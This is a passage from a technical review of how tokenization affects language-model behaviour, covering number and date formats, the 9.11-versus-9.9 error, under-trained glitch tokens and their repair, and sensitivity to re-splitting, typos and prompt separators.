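Single-digit tokens avoid both difficulties, but a ten-digit number then takes ten tokens instead of four. It is less clear whether they make a model better at arithmetic overall. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in their favour. But in the tests by Reddy and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest of the four large models and the only one with single-digit tokens. This is weak evidence against single-digit tokens, because Gemini differs from the others in many ways and the scoring counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of space before giving it.

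### Commas, points and other scripts

Reddy and colleagues also ran the most careful test of written form. They rewrote 336 sums with numbers of up to eight digits, first with other separators and then in other scripts, without changing any quantity. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.3-70B and five small models.

The table gives the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) relative to the usual format in the United States and Britain. The odds come from the study's regression, which also controls for number length, type of sum, prompt and tokens per digit.

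| Format | Example | Share in training text | Relative odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comma groups, decimal point | 922,436.38 | 63% | 1 |
| Space groups, decimal point | 922 436.38 | 8% | 0.37 |
| Apostrophe groups, decimal comma | 922'436,38 | 2% | 0.28 |
| Indian groups, decimal point | 9,22,436.38 | 10% | 0.26 |
| Space groups, decimal comma | 922 436,38 | 10% | 0.23 |
| Point groups, decimal comma | 922.436,38 | 7% | 0.10 |

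At these odds, a model that answered 90% of the sums correctly in the first format would answer about 48% correctly in the last, which is standard in much of Europe and Latin America. Digit grouping cannot explain that drop, because GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the digits into 922, 436 and 38 in both formats, and only the two punctuation marks swap places.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the result either, since the apostrophe format is rarer and did better. The more likely problem is that the swapped marks already mean something else. In "922.436,38 + 4.359", the second number is four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, but an American reader who saw it alone would read it as a little over four. Reddy and colleagues also point out that groups of digits separated by points often appear in training text as IP addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic.

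Some of the penalty comes from writing the answer rather than reading the question. Most of the prompts required an answer in the same format as the question, and the models did better when they could use any format. Two worked examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%, so the models could do most of the arithmetic once the convention was clear.

Accuracy fell more when numbers were written in other scripts. With Devanagari, Thai, Tamil or another of the 20 alternative sets of digits, the large models' accuracy dropped by about 66% to 87% on average. The same models averaged 77% to 92% accuracy when asked only to convert numbers into the digits 0 to 9, so they could usually read the digits but did not use that ability when doing arithmetic. Naming the script did not help. A list pairing each digit with its familiar equivalent helped most.

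Splitting accounts for only part of this loss. In the regression, each extra token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.82. Persian and Arabic digits, which had the smallest penalty of any script, still multiplied the odds by 0.28 after controlling for splitting. A lack of training on arithmetic in these digits probably matters more than the number of tokens.

### Scientific notation and large units

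Models also have trouble comparing two numbers written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 94%. When both numbers were in the same notation, models made no errors.

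Two of the small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number, regardless of its value. They appear to have imitated the single worked example instead of comparing the numbers. Yet linear probes on the seven models' internal activations identified the larger quantity at least 93% of the time, and ordinary further training on the task raised the models' average score from 57% to 92%. Evidently, the encoding preserved the information, but the models lacked practice in using it.

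Large units raise a similar conversion problem. English groups numbers by thousands and Chinese by ten thousands, so 3,826,995 becomes 382 ten-thousands and 6,995 in Chinese. A translator has to regroup the digits as well as replace the words. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models translated such numbers correctly 82% of the time from English to Chinese and 78% from Chinese to English. The best model, GLM-4-9b-chat, exceeded 94% on every type of number, so the difficulty is not inherent in the task.

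### Dates

A date written as eight digits has both the grouping problem and the convention problem. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits 10271606, which is 27 October 1606 in American month-first order, into 102, 716 and 06. The first piece contains the month and the first digit of the day, and the second contains the other digit of the day and the first two digits of the year.

In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) asked models the same questions with the dates in different formats. GPT-4o-mini answered 71.2% correctly when slashes separated day, month and year, and 61.2% when the digits ran together. Slashes force the tokenizer to split the date between its parts, but they also make those parts clearer to any reader, so the ten-point difference doesn't measure the effect of tokenization alone.

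The study also scored how badly each tokenizer breaks up dates. Across formats and models, the correlation between that score and accuracy was −0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in accuracy. Some comparisons show the opposite pattern. Qwen2.5-7B splits dates into single digits and so has a much worse score than Llama-3.1-8B, but it did better on all three of the study's tasks.

The effect may depend on the language. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 750 questions, each in five languages and four date formats. In date arithmetic, splitting dates into more pieces correlated with lower accuracy in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but hardly at all in English (−0.17). The researchers suggest that models have seen enough split English dates to learn to reassemble them.

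The study's results by model fit that explanation poorly, plausible as it is. Gemma 3 breaks up ordinary Arabic dates more than almost any other model tested, yet its 4-billion-parameter version scored 57% in Arabic, while Llama 2, which breaks them up least, scored 16%. These scores average three tasks, not just date arithmetic, but they suggest that a model's general competence in a language can matter more than how its tokenizer splits dates.

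### Why models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9

The best-known number error is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Number Cookbook* (2024) cites it as an example of models that can solve olympiad problems but still fail at basic number sense. A common explanation, given for example in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), is that the tokenizer splits the numbers into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9", and the model compares the last tokens, where 11 is larger than 9.

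Multi-digit tokens cannot be the whole cause, because a model with single-digit tokens can make the same mistake. Qwen2.5-7B has a single-digit tokenizer, according to *Benford's Curse* (2025). *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints an answer in which the Qwen model reasons step by step that 11 is greater than 8 and concludes that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The model never received "11" as one token, so it combined the two digits itself and then applied the wrong rule.

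The explanation also predicts that a model with multi-digit tokens will fail on every similar pair. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested five pairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a question-and-answer layout, the model got 9.8 against 9.11 wrong, but it correctly ranked 8.7 above 8.12, 7.9 above 7.85 and 3.4 above 3.25, even though comparing the last tokens would have given the wrong answer each time. In a plainer layout, it also got 9.8 against 9.11 right.

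Sandoval ran each of the main prompts 1,000 times, but with random variation switched off, so the repetitions add little evidence. Five pairs on one model are a small sample, but they are enough to show that the tokens "9", ".", "11" do not make the error inevitable.

Another possible explanation is the training data. In software releases and numbered sections, 9.11 comes after 9.9, and 9.11 also resembles the American way of writing 11 September. This would explain why models get some pairs wrong but not others of the same form. The only other pair that Llama got wrong was 10.9 and 10.11, which were both versions of Apple's Mac operating system. But 8.7 and 8.12 could also be versions or dates, and Sandoval did not measure how often any of these strings occur in training text. The explanation fits the few results but has not been properly tested.

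Qwen's written reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that models sometimes read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. A researcher could test this against the explanation based on dates and version numbers by using pairs such as 9.8 and 9.47. Because 9.47 cannot be a date and is seldom a version number, frequent errors on such pairs would favour the whole-number explanation. Each explanation could be true of different models.

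### What reasoning and calculators can fix

A model can overcome a bad grouping by rewriting the numbers before it solves the problem. When Singh and Strouse showed GPT-3.5 how to repeat each addition problem with commas before solving it, the model did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less, so the model needed the regrouped numbers in its context. Written reasoning does not help when the model applies the wrong rule, as Qwen's explanation of 9.11 shows.

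A calculator or a short program adds ten-digit numbers exactly, so a model that uses one avoids the digit-alignment problem and all other carrying errors. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls number tokenization a persistent bottleneck, but for plain arithmetic this is now true mainly when a model has to answer immediately and without tools.

The figures for written form are harder to apply to current products. Reddy and colleagues did not test step-by-step prompting or tools, and the 2026 date study deliberately excluded both. A model that reasons at length and runs code would probably lose much less than 66% of its accuracy on Thai digits, but neither study measured how much less.

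Tools cannot correct a number that the model has already misread. If a model reads the European 4.359 as a little over four, the calculator will compute correctly with a number that is a thousand times too small, which could be dangerous in a drug dose. Some inputs are ambiguous in any encoding. The date 03/07/2023 means 3 July in London and 7 March in New York, and a model can only tell which is meant from the surrounding text or by asking.

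## Vocabulary entries the model barely saw in training

Most of a model's tokens, including awkward groups of digits, appear many times in its training text. But some rarely or never appear, and the model may be unable even to repeat them. Such tokens can exist because developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so an entry stays in it even if the training text never includes it.

### How such entries get into a vocabulary

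Developers usually build a tokenizer from a smaller body of text than they use to train the model, and sometimes from quite different text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but missing from the model's training text becomes a token that the model never learns. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several such tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for programming code whose developers published the tokenizer's data. Several long tokens came from a single document, which repeated a run-together string of Latin filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be. A file of solutions to a word game produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a Swiss German dialect. BPE counts every occurrence of a pair, even if they are all in one document, so a single repetitive file can create a token.

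Reusing another model's tokenizer makes the mismatch worse. Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 suspicious tokens in each of these models and confirmed the following numbers as under-trained:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the model's training data | 10 |
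| OLMo v1.7 7B | Adapted from GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

The models differ in other ways too, but the contrast between GPT-NeoX and OLMo is what a mismatch in the data would produce.

BPE also leaves fragments behind, like "es" in the toy example, which never appears by itself once "est" exists. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username "TheNitromeFan" and "TheNitrome", a step towards building it. The tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o has an entry for "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word that software licences print in capitals.

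Some unused entries are harmless. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text. They waste space, but a user cannot trigger them by typing.

### What happens to the embedding and the answer

A token's row in the embedding table normally improves each time the token appears in the training text. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every training step. If each step shrinks a row by one part in 100,000, about 460,000 steps without the token will leave the row at 1% of its original length. Without weight decay, the row stays near its random starting values. Either way, the row holds almost no information about what the token means or how to spell it.

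When a prompt contains a token the model barely saw in training, the model still has to produce an answer, often about something else. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered sensibly. Without the space, the model received the single token "TheNitrome" and discussed curry dishes.

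A wrong answer can also look plausible to a user who doesn't know the subject. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a glitch token, and "fort awesome", which is made up of normal tokens. Asked about "fort awesome", a model correctly described a library of icons. Asked about "fortawesome", it described a game about building forts. The mention of forts suggests that the model had learned something about the token, but not enough to identify the product.

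Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins brought glitch tokens to wide attention in 2023. They found that in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the tokens closest to the average of all embeddings included strings the models could not handle, many of them usernames or parts of usernames. Land and Bartolo named their paper after the best known, " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space). Their tests confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself.

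### Searching the embedding table

Land and Bartolo automated the search for tokens that a model barely saw in training, for models whose weights are public. Most of these models have separate tables for reading tokens and choosing the next one. For them, the method ranks tokens by the length (norm) of their rows in the reading table, since weight decay or small starting values leave the rows of unseen tokens short.

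Some models use one table for both purposes, so a row changes even when its token never appears. At each step, training lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct all receive similar adjustments, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. The method takes tokens that are known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and averages their rows to get a reference u. It then calculates the cosine distance of every other row Eᵢ from u:

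Cᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction, so a small value is a warning sign.

Because an unusual row does not prove that a token causes errors, the researchers tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would lead the model to reproduce any normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

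For OLMo, running this check on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191. Of these, 175 were among the 993 most suspicious tokens, so testing 2% of the tokens found 92% of the cases. The embedding measures also closely tracked how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data, which is good evidence that lack of training causes the unusual rows. Across all the models, the method typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

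The method needs access to a model's weights, but an open model can reveal barely trained tokens in closed models that share its tokenizer. OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 use the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, whose weights the company published in 2025. The gpt-oss table has a group of very short rows, as expected. But many of its strangest entries, including Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, have unusually long rows, comparable to those of common English words. A search for short rows would miss these entries, and it is unclear why their rows are so long.

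These Chinese entries caused errors in GPT-5. In one test, GPT-5 had four attempts to translate each of 49 entries and identify its language. For 19 of them, it never got both right. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, was right every time, so the phrases themselves were not hard to translate.

### Testing every entry by asking the model

The other way to find glitch tokens is to test the model on every token in its vocabulary. Li and colleagues asked the model to repeat each token, spell it and give its length. For "Hello", the correct answers were "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 entries of three tokenizers, or 4.3%.

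In 2026, Tang and colleagues applied the same kinds of test to ten open models and found much higher failure rates. At least one test was failed by 17.2% of the vocabulary in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B. Mistral-7B had the highest rate, at 19.5%, although its vocabulary was the smallest.

These figures overstate the number of barely trained tokens. A model that has seen a token millions of times may still not know how many letters it contains, because the encoding hides them. Failing only the length test is therefore poor evidence of too little training. The spelling test has a milder form of the same problem. Tang and colleagues recalculated their results under narrower definitions, which makes it possible to separate the tests:

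| Tokens that fail | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Any of the three tests | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

Tokens that failed only the length test made up 15% to 29% of the total, depending on the model. Across all ten models, 45% of the supposed glitch tokens passed the repetition test.

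Tang and colleagues defend the length test by noting that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it. They therefore attribute the failures more to particular tokens than to a general weakness in counting. But length alone can make a token hard to measure, however often the model has seen it.

Even the repetition figures are far higher than those from the embedding search. Tang and colleagues found 11,733 repetition failures in Llama-3.1-8B, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of a vocabulary of the same size. The two studies used very different standards. Land and Bartolo excluded fragments of characters, checked only the top 2% of suspects and counted a token only if the model gave it a very low probability. Tang and colleagues included the fragments and required an exact match, so a model that dropped a space at the start of a token would presumably fail.

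Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but 28% fewer failures, probably because it is better at the tasks and not because it saw the tokens more often. The 0.4% is a better estimate of how much of Llama's vocabulary is severely under-trained, because the 17.2% includes every entry the 8B model handles unreliably, for any reason.

### Why deleting a merge rule backfires

The obvious repair is to stop the tokenizer from producing the glitch token. If the tokenizer no longer merges the final two pieces into that token, the model receives them separately, and it may have seen each piece more often in training. Tang and colleagues tried this by deleting the final merge rule of every glitch token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B.

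Deleting the tokenizer rules that form glitch tokens repaired 37% of those tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen, but it broke a larger number of normal tokens. In Qwen's vocabulary, "rastructure" is a glitch token and "Infrastructure" is a normal one. The tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so without the rule for the fragment, it can't form the whole word. The model then receives "Infrastructure" as three tokens and fails the tests on it.

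For Llama, the percentages amount to about 8,100 tokens repaired and 10,300 broken, so the overall failure rate rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. Deleting more rules, so that the tokenizer split the glitch tokens into smaller pieces, broke even more normal tokens.

### Replacing one token at a time

In GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues' own method, the tokenizer encodes the text as usual, and a small program then replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that decodes to the same text. "Infrastructure" keeps its single token, while "rastructure" by itself becomes several. The merge rules, the model and the visible text don't change.

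There may be many possible replacements, so GlitchPatch searches for a good one in advance. A quick estimate of how reliably the model handles each piece and each adjacent pair narrows the candidates down to at most eight. The model then answers 12 questions about the string with each candidate in place, and the candidate receives the score

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 · Δ / 8.

N_fix is the number of questions whose answers change from wrong to right with the replacement, and N_reg is the number whose answers change from right to wrong. The model originally answered m₊ questions correctly, and Δ is the number of extra tokens.

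Suppose the model originally answered 3 of the 12 questions correctly. A two-token replacement that fixes 7 answers and spoils none scores 7/12 − 0.02/8, or about 0.58. If it also spoils one of the original 3, its score drops by 2/3 to about −0.09. GlitchPatch accepts a replacement only if it scores above 0.05 and passes seven separate check questions.

Averaged over the ten models, this repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens, compared with 70.7% for the best earlier method, which modifies the model. By design, the program never replaces normal tokens, so none got worse. Among tokens that originally failed repetition, the average was still 82.2%, so the benefit does not depend on the questionable length test.

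The repair rate depended heavily on the choice of replacement. Splitting each glitch token into the two pieces from its last merge repaired only 38% to 44% of them in the three models tested. Splitting them into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%, even with no limit on the number of tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no possible replacement because they were single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens could spell.

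The repair also helped on tasks that resemble real use. The researchers sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and put them into questions about named things, sentences to copy, and the names of variables or functions in code. Replacing the tokens raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. The text stayed the same, so the gain is direct evidence that the encoding caused many of the errors. The results also show that passing the three tests does not guarantee success in a longer task.

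### Reports of glitch tokens in recent models

Tang and colleagues cite reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as evidence that the problem persists in current models. The GPT-5 report does support this. Besides mistranslating the Chinese phrases, GPT-5 produced a Malayalam word for "people" when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population".

The citation for GPT-6 is a forum bug report whose title describes an "infinite token repetition loop". A loop alone does not show that a glitch token was involved, because models also loop for other reasons.

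*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that the words "see the below" followed by a dash made Claude Opus 5 write strange texts, as if it were completing the user's unfinished message. This is a different problem, because the trigger was an ordinary phrase and a punctuation mark rather than a rare vocabulary entry.

The blog post *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) examines a closely related effect using more than 1,300 requests. A message of just three hyphens often led the model to write a whole story or essay, as did two hash signs. Both are formatting marks in Markdown, a common plain-text format for documents, and they must be frequent in training data. The HTML code for a horizontal line, which means the same as three hyphens, did not trigger the behaviour.

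Given three hyphens and no other instructions, the model produced documents in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. After the blogger added a line telling the model that it was chatting with a user, this fell to 0 of 24. That line would not make up for a token's missing training, so the model more likely treated the message as the start of a document. In one run, the model also got stuck repeating words such as "Done" and "Final", although the prompt contained no rare token.

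OpenAI's products provide better evidence of a continuing problem, though here the strange strings appear in the output. According to an investigation by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), developers began to see Chinese gambling advertisements in answers from OpenAI's coding tool Codex in January 2026. In February, GPT-5.2 produced such text when it should have called a tool. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem on 25 July and expected a future model to fix it, but from August similar phrases appeared in ChatGPT's conversation titles.

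The site concluded that some of these phrases were junk entries in the vocabulary. This is plausible because Land and Bartolo found tokens from Chinese lottery advertisements in GPT-4o's tokenizer in 2024, but it does not explain why the models began to produce these phrases two years later. GlitchPatch could not prevent these errors because it changes only the model's input.

### How often glitch tokens occur in text

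A token that was rare in the training data will also be rare in similar text. Tang and colleagues counted the questions that contained at least one glitch token, under their broad definition, in four standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Questions with a glitch token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | Programming | 7.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4% |
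| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.6% |
| All four | | 1.9% |

Glitch tokens make up about 15% of an average vocabulary in the study, so if they appeared as often as other entries, almost every question would contain one. But benchmark questions are tidier than most of what people type, and glitch tokens are probably more common in text full of product names, usernames or database fields, as the programming figure suggests.

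Even when a glitch token is present, it seldom affects the answer. GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 cases across the ten models and changed the result in only 7, correcting 5 answers and making 2 wrong. A physics question, for example, may contain an odd fragment that is irrelevant to the solution. The danger is greater when the string itself matters, as when a model has to copy an account name or look up a product.

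## The same text segmented, spelled or laid out differently

GlitchPatch works only because models can often handle token sequences that were absent from their training data. Nearly all training text is in its canonical tokenization, so it was not obvious that other tokenizations would work. Testing a model on the same text split into different tokens directly measures how much it depends on its tokenizer.

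### Splitting every word in an unfamiliar way

Zheng and colleagues ran this test on 20 benchmarks covering subjects such as school science, common sense, trivia and mathematics. They encoded each prompt in the usual way, then with a split chosen at random from all the finer ones, and then character by character. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

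| Model | Random split | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. With random splits, Qwen lost only 1.8 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, but 16.8 of its 72.4 points on Winograd, which asks what a pronoun refers to. OLMo dropped from 77.0% to 39.6% on ARC-Challenge. Most of those questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and OLMo lost nearly three-quarters of its lead over guessing.

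All three models had gone through instruction tuning, a later stage of training on example requests and replies. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, cannot handle unfamiliar splits. Given a request split into single characters, one base model began its answer "I aam glade tio hear". To find out what instruction tuning adds, Zheng and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B in several ways and measured the share of common English words in its output. The share was 0.79 with normal tuning and fell to 0.07 when they removed the markers that separate the request from the reply. It was 0.18 when they kept the markers but put half of a single passage on each side. A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout worked about as well as the chat markers, so the model seems to need real requests with replies and some visible boundary between them.

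The researchers suggest that both kinds of model recognise oddly split words but take them for misspellings. A base model then continues in the same style, while a tuned model has learned to write a clean reply however messy the request. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated 90.8% of oddly split words, and the tuned version 92.0%. But when given a real misspelling in its usual tokens and a correct word in unusual ones, both did little better than chance at picking the misspelling. The explanation fits the results well. It also suggests that good benchmark scores are weak evidence of how a model will do at tasks such as proofreading, where it has to know exactly what the text contains.

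People cannot produce these sequences by typing, because the tokenizer always applies the same rules. They arise mainly when developers change a tokenizer after training, for example to remove unused entries or add a language.

### Changed tokens and unchanged words

Models can also write a word in different tokens from the ones they read. Most vocabularies have one entry for "February" and another for the same word with a space before it. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put brackets around 5% of the less common words in news articles and asked open models to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes repeated the original word in different tokens. The researchers call these phantom edits and conclude that the models mistook a change of tokens for a change of words.

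The brackets may explain many of these cases more simply. In Gemma3-4B, 72% of the phantom edits swapped a single token for another single token, mainly because of pairs with and without a leading space. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so adding or dropping the bracket changes the token even if the model is only copying the word. Copying the word would be an ordinary failure to follow the instruction.

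When Ayoobi and colleagues also barred the models from using the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5% of attempts, and the models made more real replacements. The paper takes this as evidence that the models already had the ability, but a model that cannot write a word has to write a different one, whatever made it repeat the word before. About 20% of Gemma's phantom edits used more tokens than the original, such as "un", "bel" and "ievable" for "unbelievable". These are harder to explain by brackets, although the models sampled tokens partly at random, which sometimes produces unlikely ones.

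Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, asked whether split words do harm in ordinary text. They gave each word w that the tokenizer splits into k tokens a penalty,

CP(w) = (c / k) · Σᵢ (1 − P(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each piece tᵢ, and c is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and 1 for other words. A word in one piece has no penalty. A split word has a high penalty if the model did not expect its pieces. The researchers compared the worst penalty in each input with whether the model answered correctly, using seven datasets and four models. In 17 of the 28 combinations, the inputs with wrong answers had significantly higher penalties. Chance alone would produce one or two such results.

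The connection is real but does not show that splitting causes the errors. Split words are usually rare words, which also tend to appear in harder questions, and the penalty rises with the model's surprise, which difficult text would cause anyway. Counting input tokens alone gave significant results in 12 of the 28 combinations. In six combinations, the inputs with correct answers contained more split words on average than those with wrong answers. Pawar and colleagues call bad tokenization a weak cause. The random splits are better evidence because they leave the question unchanged, and they also suggest a small average effect for the better models.

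### Typing errors, accents and decorative letters

Real users mistype words, leave out accents or paste in unusual characters, and these small changes can alter the tokens completely. If someone types the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") without the space, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", so neither "gün" nor "sayısı" is among the tokens.

Existing models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much the tokenizer contributes. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. The models had the same design and mix of training text in five languages, and any token they shared began with the same embedding. Their vocabularies ranged from 259 entries, mostly single bytes, to more than 256,000.

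The test questions were simple ones, such as completing "The capital of France is", which most of the models answered correctly. Native speakers then wrote altered versions of each question. The paper reports the share of the original accuracy A that a model loses,

(A_original − A_altered) / A_original.

The averages below cover 11 kinds of alteration, of which the table shows four.

| Tokenizer | Average | English spelling and grammar errors | English typos and other noise | Formulas in LaTeX | Decorative characters |
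| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TokenMonster | 17% | 8% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| XGLM | 22% | 10% | 12% | 29% | 11% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 22% | 4% | 14% | 17% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 8% | 16% | 24% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 | 26% | 11% | 15% | 17% | 59% |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 27% | 18% | 14% | 27% | 54% |
| All 14 | 24% | 11% | 15% | 22% | 53% |

TokenMonster's model had the smallest drop in score when the questions were altered, even though the tokenizer's 32,000 entries come only from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest it helps that TokenMonster uses the same entry for a word whether or not a space comes before it, so the model sees fewer versions of each word. This is plausible, but the tokenizers differ in too many ways to confirm it. The model also scored lower on the unaltered questions, so its score had less room to fall.

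ByT5 did best on English spelling errors. A wrong letter changes only one or two of its tokens but can make an ordinary tokenizer split the whole word differently. ByT5 needs many more tokens for the same text, so training all the models on the same number of tokens gave ByT5 about 100 gigabytes of text and the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer 471. A check with equal amounts of text suggested that this difference did not explain the models' robustness.

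Decorative characters did the most damage. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate numbers for circled letters and other styled versions of the alphabet. People can read these easily, but most tokenizers treat them as unrelated to the plain letters. XGLM lost only 11% because its tokenizer converts them to plain letters before splitting the text. This conversion removes the styling, so the model can neither detect nor reproduce it.

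Some of these losses have causes other than tokenization. A misspelling can make a word ambiguous for any reader. The test questions were also chosen from those the models already answered correctly, so almost any rewriting was likely to lower the scores. This selection inflates the losses more than it inflates the differences between tokenizers.

### A row of letters with different separators

Layout can matter even when the content could hardly be simpler. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many there were. They made the row longer one letter at a time and estimated the length up to which a model was usually exactly right. This counting capacity had a median of 50, and the best model reached 627. They then changed the separators for 16 of the models, including these:

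| Model | Comma | Space | Vertical bar | Section sign (§) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 141 | 97 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 217 | 295 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 125 | 170 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | 132 | 45 | 137 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 42 | 76 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 12 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

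Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 with commas and to 19 with section signs. A repeat of the comma test gave 64, so small differences in the table mean little. Noise is very unlikely to explain a fall to 19, however. The section sign cut the capacity of five of the 16 models to a third or less and hardly affected three others.

Dai and Fan also varied the letter, for a total of 11 encodings. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between encodings for only 6%. The remaining 18% came from measurement noise and from individual models reacting differently to particular encodings. The encodings' share is small partly because the 16 models differ so widely in capacity. Among six open models with more similar capacities, encodings accounted for 30% of the variance and models for 39%. A user of Claude Sonnet 5 also couldn't tell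 from the overall 6% that section signs are a problem for that model.

The number of tokens does not explain the effect. Across the 16 models, it accounted for about 1% of the variation within each model. In one case, the section sign added only a tenth of a token per item but reduced capacity by three-quarters. Unfamiliarity may be the reason, since people often separate items with commas and almost never with section signs, but then it is unclear why Gemini 3.7 Flash was unaffected.

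Reasoning did not help most models either. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Some models gained or lost a lot. Spelling a word out makes its letters easier to count, but in a row of identical letters nothing distinguishes one from the next, so a model cannot tell which item a note in its working refers to. Copying the row does not reliably solve this, because both models that tried it made mistakes after a few hundred items. A short program would count the row exactly, but the researchers had switched tools off.

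### Prompt templates and the marking of answers

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) found that changes to a prompt's layout, such as its spacing, separators and capital letters, could move accuracy by up to 76 points. Many benchmarks show a model a few worked examples before the question, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character between those examples. Across 30 characters tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst scores was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B.

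GPT-4o had an even larger gap, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". But its average over all the separators was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and most separators must have worked reasonably well. Telling Qwen which separator the prompt used raised its score by about 14 points, so some of the errors probably came from failing to separate one example from the next.

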